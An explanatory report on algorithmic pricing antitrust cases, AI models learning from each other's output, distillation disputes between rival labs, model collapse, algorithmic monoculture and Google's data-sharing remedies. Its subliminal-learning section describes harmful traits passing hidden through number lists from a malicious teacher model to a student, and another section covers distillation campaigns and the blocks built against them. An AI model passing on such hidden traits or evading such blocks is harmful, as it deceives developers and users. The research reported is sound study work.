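Competitors' use of the same supplier isn't enough to prove an illegal agreement, as a case about hotel software shows. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests accused hotels on the Las Vegas Strip of raising room rates through Cendyn's pricing software. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2025. By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another and were challenging only each hotel's licence with Cendyn. They didn't allege that Cendyn passed confidential data between hotels, and each hotel remained free to set its own rates.

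*Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars* concerned Atlantic City casino hotels that also used Cendyn's software. The guests in this case did allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the case in September 2024, noting that the guests hadn't alleged that the software pooled the hotels' private data. The hotels had also started using the software at different times over many years and could reject its recommendations. The guests appealed.

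RealPage's clients also joined at different times and could reject recommendations, but the judge in the renters' case let their claim proceed. The main difference was that landlords had allegedly shared private data knowing that competitors were doing the same. He still refused to treat the arrangement as ordinary price-fixing, which US law bans outright (the per se rule). Instead, he applied the rule of reason, under which plaintiffs must also prove harm to competition. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists his reasons, including the staggered adoption and the lack of direct communication or any way to enforce the scheme.

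Two hotels' programs depend on each other if they react to each other's public rates, but that alone doesn't meet these legal tests. Rivals who secretly agree to follow a supplier's advice can break the law even if their programs never exchange data.

### California and New York

Two states have passed laws aimed at shared pricing software. California's applies to all industries and took effect in January 2026. It covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms. It is illegal to use or supply such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce someone into adopting its recommendations. The law also lets plaintiffs bring a case without first ruling out the possibility that the firms acted independently.

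New York's law, effective 15 December 2025, covers only housing but goes further. Landlords break it if they knowingly or recklessly set rents using software that collects and analyses information from two or more landlords and recommends rents or other lease terms. The information doesn't have to be private. A program that reads two landlords' public listings and recommends a rent to a third could therefore comply with the federal settlement but violate New York law. The same program would generally be legal in California if there were no agreement or coercion.

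RealPage sued New York in November 2025, arguing that the law violates its constitutional right to free speech. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis have also moved to stop landlords from using such software.

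## Language models trained on each other's output

Text from one company's language model often becomes another company's training data. Sometimes a rival collects it on purpose, and sometimes its web crawler picks it up along with everything else on a page. Landlords knew that RealPage would pool the records they sent it, but language model developers usually have no such arrangement.

### Four routes between models

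| Route | How it works | One way or a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A developer puts questions to another company's model and trains on the answers | One way, unless the other company also learns from the first |
| Text on the web | People post what a model wrote, and developers collect it for later models | A loop, because any developer can collect any model's text |
| Shared training sets | Developers train on the same collections of text | Neither, as long as people wrote the text |
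| Grading and labelling | One company's model scores another's answers or sorts its training data | One way, unless the companies grade for each other |

Language models' training sets overlap heavily. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, compared developers' published descriptions of their data. GPT, Llama and PaLM models were all trained on Wikipedia, collections of books, and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Most developers stopped publishing such details after 2023.

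A shared archive of human writing makes models similar without making them depend on one another, just as rain led the two umbrella sellers to charge matching prices. But once the archive contains model-written text, each model affects what every developer's next model learns. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote up to 40% of the content on some popular sites, such as Quora.

One model can influence another by grading its answers. Suppose developer A's model writes ten answers to each question, developer B's model scores them, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. A's model then moves towards whatever B's model scores highly, even if it is never trained on text that B's model wrote. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that language models acting as judges favour models that make mistakes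 similar to their own. A developer that uses a rival's model as a judge may therefore be training its own model to resemble the rival's.

### Distillation between rival laboratories

Laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In early 2025 OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, Liu reported for CNN in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026).

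Later that month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives much larger figures. They cover different periods, so the last column converts them to daily averages.

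| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

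According to Anthropic, Zhipu also used Claude to judge its models' outputs and filter its training data, so some of this traffic was for grading rather than for answers to copy. The totals don't show how much of any model's ability came from Claude. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise says it is unclear how large a role distillation has played in China's AI sector as a whole. It also reports that in an advisory of 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

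The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story, and in June Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. In July, however, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the American claims lacked any evidence and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September the ministry called distillation a common way for models to learn from one another, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. This second reply defends the practice more than it denies it. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that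 the American companies also face complaints about their own use of other people's data.

### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic traced the campaigns through account records and, in some cases, information from other companies. Those records may well identify who sent the requests, but outsiders can't check them, and they don't show what the senders did with the answers.

The argument over Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how hard it is to tell from a finished model whether it was trained on another model's output. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build it. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers replied there was no evidence. OpenAI's president thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi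 K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Distillation from Claude would explain this, but so would training on Claude conversations posted online. The Decoder suggested that K3's weaker results in cyber security and mathematics could be another sign of distillation, but they could equally mean that Moonshot put less work into those subjects.

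People in the industry also disagree about how much distillation matters. Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, says in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that the worries are overblown because distillation is only a small part of training. But a short final stage can greatly change a model's behaviour. Anthropic reports that its own distillation experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than its rivals collected. Anthropic has an interest in this finding because it cites distillation as a reason for tighter controls on chip exports.

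### What distillation does to both sides

Anthropic says that its safeguards don't carry over to models distilled from its own, though the copying company could build safeguards itself. Anthropic also says that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even from exchanges that hardly mention those subjects. This is plausible because general reasoning helps with almost any task.

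Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot reportedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If the allegations are true, the quality of the service those customers received depended on a competitor's model, and their private data went to a company they hadn't chosen.

Data is usually the slowest channel, but a company can redirect its data collection quickly. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax's customers would notice a difference only after the next round of training.

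American companies also use Chinese models to build their own. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, a US laboratory, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling, and that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build Composer 2. If Moonshot did distil Claude, some of Claude's habits may have reached Inkling through Kimi. This would become a loop only if Anthropic's models in turn learned from Kimi or Inkling. They might do so by accident, through text on the web, but nobody has measured this.

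Distillation by rivals has also led Anthropic to change what Claude's ordinary customers receive, and this effect is better documented. Anthropic made Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and added programs that block suspicious requests. EconoTimes reports Anthropic's estimate that these measures cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. Some customers had to update their software, and the blocking programs could stop up to 0.1% of harmless requests.

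### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) tested what happens when each language model learns from text written by the one before it. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a new dataset of the same size. They then trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, rose from about 20 to 28 (lower is better). The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

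Rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in 1% of texts and each model trains on 100 texts. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains the fact, in which case the model can't pass it on. If each later model trains only on the previous model's text, the fact never comes back.

But developers don't normally throw away their old data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both replacing the data in each round and adding to it. They trained small language models on children's stories, and other kinds of models on molecules and pictures of faces. Replacing the data made results steadily worse, while adding to it prevented the decline. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the story experiment tested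 whether errors build up over generations, not whether human text is a better starting point.

A small example illustrates the difference. A program estimates the average height in a town from 100 people, whose heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, so its estimate is typically off by 10/√100, or 1 cm. The program then generates 100 artificial heights with the same spread around its estimate, and the next version learns from those. The table shows each version's typical error (standard deviation).

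| Version | Replacing the old data | Adding to the old data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 cm | 1.00 cm |
| 2 | 1.41 cm | 1.12 cm |
| 5 | 2.24 cm | 1.21 cm |
| 10 | 3.16 cm | 1.24 cm |
| 100 | 10.00 cm | 1.28 cm |

With replacement, every version inherits its predecessor's error and adds a new one of the same size. The squared error after *n* versions is therefore *1 + 1 + 1 + …*, or *n*. If the data accumulates, the second batch is only half of what version 2 learns from, the third batch is a third of what version 3 learns from, and so on. The squared error is then

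*1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²*,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same bound for linear regression, a standard method of fitting a line to data.

Version 100 in the right-hand column has to learn from 10,000 heights, though, and developers can't increase their computing budgets forever. If each version instead learns from 100 heights picked at random from everything collected so far, the typical error levels off at about 1.7 cm, which is worse than with full accumulation. Vu and colleagues think this method is closest to practice, since published descriptions of Llama, GPT and Phi models suggest that developers reuse some old data and add newer web pages.

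Both sides of this debate are right about their own experiments. Models collapse when the original data is discarded, but developers have little reason to discard it, so the practical danger is smaller.

### Several models learning from one another

When the artificial text comes from several developers' models, one model can learn what another has lost. In Vu and colleagues' theory, each developer starts with some public and some private data. In every later round, it gives weight α to new text from all the models and weight 1 − α to its original data.

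Suppose two programs estimate the average height in the same town, each using its own sample of 100 people. Each new version of a program bases half its estimate on that program's original records and half on a pool of 200 artificial heights, 100 from each program.

| | At the start | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of each program | 1.00 cm | 0.89 cm |
| Typical gap between the two estimates | 1.41 cm | 0.71 cm |
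| Correlation between their errors | 0 | 0.68 |

Both programs improve, because the artificial heights carry information about the 100 people that only the other program measured. But the programs also start to make the same mistakes. A customer who checks one against the other will find them agreeing more often, and may trust them more than the small improvement justifies.

The loop gain here is α, which equals one half, so disturbances die out, as they do for learners that reach a performatively stable equilibrium. When α is 1, disturbances never die out, and the two programs give identical estimates that drift further and further from the truth.

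Vu and colleagues also ran the process with three copies of a small language model, OPT-350m. They trained one on science questions, one on school mathematics and one on primary-school science, then trained the copies on each other's text for 15 rounds. Without shared text, a model's error score on another's speciality was around 3, compared with around 2 for the specialist. When half the training data came from the models, the gap largely closed.

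These gains are probably larger than they would be on the web. The copies wrote their text in response to prompts from their own private datasets, so the others trained on text focused on each speciality. Web pages contain far more irrelevant material, and also new writing by people, which the experiment left out.

### Subliminal learning

Models can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything besides numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student, a version of GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

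Harmful traits passed on in the same way. When earlier training had made the teacher malicious, students trained only on the numbers it generated gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, while the original model never did.

Cloud and colleagues found that this normally worked only when teacher and student came from the same starting model. A short calculation shows why that matters. Let the teacher be the starting model with its weights shifted by a small amount Δ. If *J* describes how a model's outputs change with its weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by *JΔ*. One small training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

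*step = η Jᵀ(JΔ)*,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own shift is

*Δ · step = η|JΔ|²*,

which can't be negative. Training on any of the teacher's outputs therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is, even if the outputs are only numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, so the guarantee no longer applies.

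### Does it need a shared starting model?

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports the original finding. It tested preferences for three animals and found no transfer between the Qwen and OLMo model families in either direction. A Qwen student named cats 2.0% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats, and 1.2% of the time afterward.

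But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, detected weak transfer between different models. They ran thousands of tests with small models from the Pythia family and counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group. The last column covers only students that passed this threshold, so the typical effect over all runs is smaller.

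| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and a different architecture (OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

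Transfer can therefore happen without shared starting weights, but it is far weaker. Shared training texts also matter. In the OLMo family, students that shared only the teacher's training texts picked up slightly more than students that shared only its starting weights.

One explanation is that a biased teacher uses some numbers more often than others. Tang and colleagues generated artificial lists that copied only these frequencies. The lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models, so the frequencies can't be the whole explanation.

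Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also depended heavily on context. One student model, trained by a teacher model that favored wolves, mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when its instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when it had no instructions.

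Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected part of this by choosing the best learning rate for each size of LoRA correction. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, the smallest correction led the student to name cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full retraining. But full retraining also transferred the preference when there was far more data. Tang and colleagues also found this, so LoRA strengthens the effect but isn't its only cause. Developers therefore can't rely on gentle fine-tuning for protection, because restricting how far the student could change made it pick up more of the hidden preference.

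For rivals that train their models from scratch, hidden signals in numbers look like a minor risk, and traits are more likely to spread through ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe experiments by Draganov and others in which a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, passed between model families through answers to everyday instructions, even though the researchers had removed every answer that a language model flagged as related to the preference. Later work showed that people and models could often still find traces of the preference in the remaining answers, so the signal was probably in the meaning of the text and a better filter might catch it.

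However, many commercial models are built from existing ones. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, according to MarketWatch, and any company can download that model and do the same. Two models built from it meet the condition for strong transfer, even if their developers have never been in contact. If one company then trains its model on the other's output, the model could pick up traits that neither company can find by reading the data. Nobody has yet shown this happening between commercial products.

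### How alike language models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of language models' answers to open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. They collected 26,000 real requests and had each of 25 models answer 100 of them 50 times. They scored the answers' similarity in meaning, with 1 being identical. For 79% of the requests, a model's own answers averaged above 0.8, even at settings meant to encourage variety. Answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly wrote that it was a river or a weaver.

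Answers to the same request share a subject, so they will be somewhat similar whether models or people write them. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models with people on standard creativity tests and found that different models' answers resembled each other much more than different people's answers did.

Models also often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options, chance would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

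Some of those shared errors may be correct answers that the test marked wrong. The questions came from MMLU, a popular test, and Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain a mistake, such as a wrong answer key. For a model that scores 88%, such questions could account for up to half of its apparent errors. Good models would tend to agree on these questions because their answers are right. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors, but the study that found this link also found correlated errors when models judged job applicants' CVs.

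### Common data or mutual training

None of these measurements shows why the models are alike. In the example with two height programs, mutual training gave their errors a correlation of 0.68. The errors would have had the same correlation without mutual training if the programs' original samples had shared 68 of their 100 people, so an observer who saw only the estimates couldn't tell which had happened.

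Common human data must explain some of the similarity, since the documented overlap in training sets goes back to models from before ChatGPT. "Time is a river" is an old metaphor that appears many times in any large collection of English. But shared human writing doesn't easily explain why models vary less than the people who wrote it. Similar fine-tuning methods could explain that, because they reward the kind of answer that most raters like. Training on the output of a few leading models could also explain it.

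In the Artificial Hivemind study, DeepSeek-V3's answers were about as similar to GPT-4o's (0.81) as to those of Alibaba's Qwen-max (0.82). This is consistent with DeepSeek having learned from OpenAI's models, but Jiang and colleagues also list shared data pipelines as a possible cause. They couldn't test either explanation because the companies keep their training data secret. Vu and colleagues also leave open how much of the similarity comes from models training on each other's output.

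A developer could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one on web pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and one on newer pages, then checking which is more like competitors' models. But if people have started to write more like chatbots, the newer pages would make the second model more like competitors' models even if those pages contained no model-written text.

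## Shared suppliers, required data access and trade between AI agents

Products from different companies can also behave alike because they use the same model. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Apple has signed a multi-year deal to build Google's Gemini model into its assistant, Siri. How quickly a change to Gemini reaches Siri's users depends on the contract, for example whether it lets Apple keep using an older version.

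### A cloud outage

Many companies also run their software on the same rented computers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, published an account of an outage that began in its Northern Virginia data centres on 19 October 2025. Several copies of one program kept the internet addresses of a database service, DynamoDB, up to date. One copy ran unusually late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy was deleting old sets at that moment and removed this one too, which left DynamoDB without any address. Customers' programs couldn't connect to DynamoDB for almost three hours, and the resulting faults in other AWS services lasted until the following afternoon.

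This was an interaction inside AWS between copies of a program that one company had designed. AWS's customers were linked by common dependence, so two companies whose AI assistants kept their records in DynamoDB would have lost service at the same moment without either reacting to the other. Customers do become coupled to some extent during a recovery, when thousands of programs try to reconnect at once and slow each other down.

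### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

A shared supplier can also do harm when its product works as intended. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that gives all its users the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than any one recruiter, but recruiters make mistakes independently. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the available candidate it ranks highest.

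In a small example of how this can go wrong, two firms choose from three candidates, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. A recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Each ranks her last the rest of the time. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses a recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 35% | 52.5% |
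| Firm uses a recruiter | 32.5% | 37.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whichever option the other chooses, so both use it. Each then has a 35% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 37.5% if both had used recruiters. When the shared algorithm misses her, both firms pass her over, whereas a second recruiter might have noticed her.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer. They prove that it can happen however accurate the recruiters are, if two conditions hold. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

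The calculated losses are small. In one case, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's hire is worth 0.551 on average if all the firms use the algorithm and 0.552 if none does. In another, with two firms, the loss is about 4%. Some patterns of error don't meet the conditions. In one standard model of ranking, sharing a tool makes no difference. In another model, with 15 candidates, the firm that hires second can do better with its rival's algorithm than with an equally accurate recruiter.

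Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, set a limit on the damage. They prove that in any equilibrium, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of tools, for any number of firms and tools. The proof starts from the people whom the firms would hire under that best choice:

- If at least half of their value lies in people whom other firms have already hired in the equilibrium by the time a firm's turn comes, the equilibrium includes that half.
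- If not, more than half of the value is still available when the firms' turns come, and they could expect to gain at least that much by switching tools. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so together they must already be doing at least as well.

The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that each tool is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly, wherever they appear in the ranking. The example above breaks the second assumption, because a recruiter or algorithm that misses the outstanding candidate always puts her last. The loss in that example is still well within the limit: the best arrangement, one algorithm and one recruiter, gives an 85% chance that somebody hires her, compared with 70% in equilibrium. But Kleinberg and Raghavan find that if a bad hire can cost more than he brings in, a shared tool can turn a positive total value into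 a negative one.

### Rejected everywhere

A shared hiring tool that does little harm to employers can still do great harm to the people it ranks low. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used the same screening company, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who played like a sample of at least 50 of the client's current employees. It reused each applicant's game results for any other application within 330 days.

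The models rejected 42% of applications on average, and usually no human looked at the rejected applications. Among people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four, and among those who applied for ten, they rejected 4% for all ten. If each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. After accounting for differences in rejection rates between positions, the researchers still found significantly more blanket rejection than chance would produce.

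The shared vendor may not have caused all of this, since some people apply for jobs that don't suit them and would do badly with any employer. Bommasani and colleagues respond with data from an earlier experiment, in which Kline and others sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of blanket rejection there matched what independent decisions would produce. But Kline's team had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so there were no weak applicants for every company to reject. A better comparison would use real applicants whom several unrelated vendors had assessed.

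Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Each applicant passed at least 52 of them, but people don't apply for every job. Among only the models that an applicant was likely to face, she needed 25 applications to bring her risk of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Averages can also hide harm to groups. Across all positions, the models recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white applicants, which is above the 80% threshold that US regulators use to look for discrimination. But in about 11% of positions, the ratio was significantly below that threshold.

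Systems from different vendors can also fail the same people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others between 2020 and 2022. In one speech recognition test, three companies' systems got 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings wrong. All three failed on 12.9% of recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent. As with the correlated errors of language models, common training data might explain this, or some recordings may be harder.

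Systems improved least on examples that their competitors also got wrong. When one system improved, examples that both of its competitors got wrong made up only 10% of its gains, although they made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. Human experts aren't necessarily more varied, since dermatologists' results in a test of skin disease diagnosis were even more alike than the models' results.

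In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture excludes more people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. If they all use the same algorithm, a candidate who comes second at one firm is first in line at the next. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that discrimination is easier to detect in a single algorithm than in the combined results of many. They take the loss of independent judgements more seriously. They think combining many algorithms into one could restore these judgements, but aren't sure this is practical.

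Their argument about numbers is convincing for jobs but not for speech recognition, where serving one person doesn't prevent the system from serving another. It is also weaker for loans if banks approve everyone above a fixed score. Even when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared tool could keep the same person out of work year after year.

### Search data that Google must share

Courts and regulators can force a company to supply its rivals. In August 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised internet search. Google had paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $20 billion a year to make its search engine the default, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. His final judgment, issued in December 2025, requires Google to share data and to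 supply search results to "qualified competitors".

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, also requires Google to share search data. The table compares this duty with the US remedy. The EU terms come from the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, and the US terms come from Sharma, Business Standard, MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies* and the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*.

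| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What Google must share | Some data on its web index and on users' searches, plus search results and text ads for rivals to show | Anonymised records of queries, rankings, clicks and views |
| What it keeps | Advertising data, algorithms, ranking signals and trained models | Algorithms, account details and individual search histories |
| How fresh the data is | A single snapshot | Regular updates, at least seven days old |
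| Who qualifies | Firms with a credible plan to compete, good data security and no risk to US security | Search services with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU that are either two years old or well funded |
| Do AI companies qualify? | Yes, if they compete with Google in search or AI | Yes, if their chatbots offer search |
| Main limits | Rivals can use Google's results for at most 40% of queries in the first year, and fewer later | No training of general-purpose AI models, no use for advertising, no systematic copying of Google's results |

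In the models of voluntary data sharing, the firm with the most data is usually the least willing to pool it. Google's first offer in the EU fits this pattern. It left out at least 90% of unique queries and excluded chatbots, and the Commission found no meaningful uptake. Under the new rules, rivals pay roughly what the sharing costs Google, plus a reasonable return.

Google must still delete queries with rare words such as full names, and each user must be in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, language and type of device. This protects privacy but makes the data less useful to small search engines, which have the least information about rare queries.

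A rival that shows Google's results depends on Google at runtime, so a change in Google's ranking could reach the rival's users the same day. Shared click records are more like training data and affect the rival more slowly. They can still pass on some of Google's choices, because people tend to click on whatever a search engine puts at the top.

In the RealPage case, by contrast, the US government stopped one landlord's private data from reaching another's software. The cases differ because landlords' records helped to set prices, while search records help a rival improve its product.

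In late 2026 the two sides in the US case were still arguing over how to carry out the judgment. In May, Mehta had refused to suspend data sharing during the appeals because the sharing was still months away, and he required 45 days' notice before it starts. In October, Google complained that officials were demanding more than the court had ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

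A committee of experts that oversees the remedy then told the court in November that Google could supply search results to generative AI companies while blocking "grounding", in which a chatbot bases its answer on search results (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). With such a block, an AI company could presumably show Google's links but not have its chatbot write answers from them. The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

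In the EU, Google must also begin sharing data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google has challenged the order and asked the EU's General Court to suspend it. A Google spokesperson argued that the order risks serious harm to users' privacy (CNA, *Google asks EU court to suspend order*). At the start of November, the court hadn't announced when it would rule. The law firm Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) points out that if Google shares the data and later wins, it can't get the data back.

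### Agents that trade with each other

Customers and businesses can also have AI agents deal with each other. This requires common technical standards, because the agents' developers may never have been in contact. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) mention two in *Virtual Agent Economies*: Agent2Agent, for messages between agents, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data. Payments need further rules, since a shop has to know that the customer approved a purchase. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, customers sign digital "mandates" that record what their agents may buy.

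Tomašev and colleagues imagine two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend on something its user cares about more. They expect such bargaining to get faster as each assistant looks for a better deal, and cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better terms. Negotiations too fast for anyone to follow would be tightly coupled. They propose a separate currency for agents, which would make a crisis among agents less likely to spread to the rest of the economy.

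Microsoft researchers tested trade between agents in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where assistants shop on behalf of customers and other agents represent the businesses. The assistants strongly preferred the first offer they received. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) reports that this gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. If real customers used such assistants, businesses would compete to answer first, and each one that sped up would put pressure on the others to do the same.

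The order in which products are listed also affects which ones AI models choose. Affonso cites a benchmark called ACES, in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the page 77% of the time. Newer models may be less easily influenced, but many people already rely on AI shopping tools. Amazon says 250 million customers have used its shopping assistant, Rufus.

### When platforms and sellers exploit the same agent

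Affonso simulated a market in which an online platform and six sellers learn to take advantage of a shopping agent. In each of 20,000 rounds, the platform chooses how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on sellers' bids for a prominent place. Each seller chooses a bid and how aggressively to word its product description. The platform and sellers all use Q-learning, the method from the pricing experiments. The shopping agent is a formula that gives products extra points for a high rank, a badge or an aggressive description. Consumer surplus here is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

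| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Only the platform | 0.222 | −27% |
| Only the sellers | 0.333 | +10% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37% |

If the two effects were merely additive, consumers would lose about 17%, less than half the actual loss. While the platform ranked by quality, sellers' aggressive descriptions did no harm, because the best sellers earned the most per sale and could afford to describe their products more aggressively. Once the platform sold its top places, low-quality sellers could buy them, and the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

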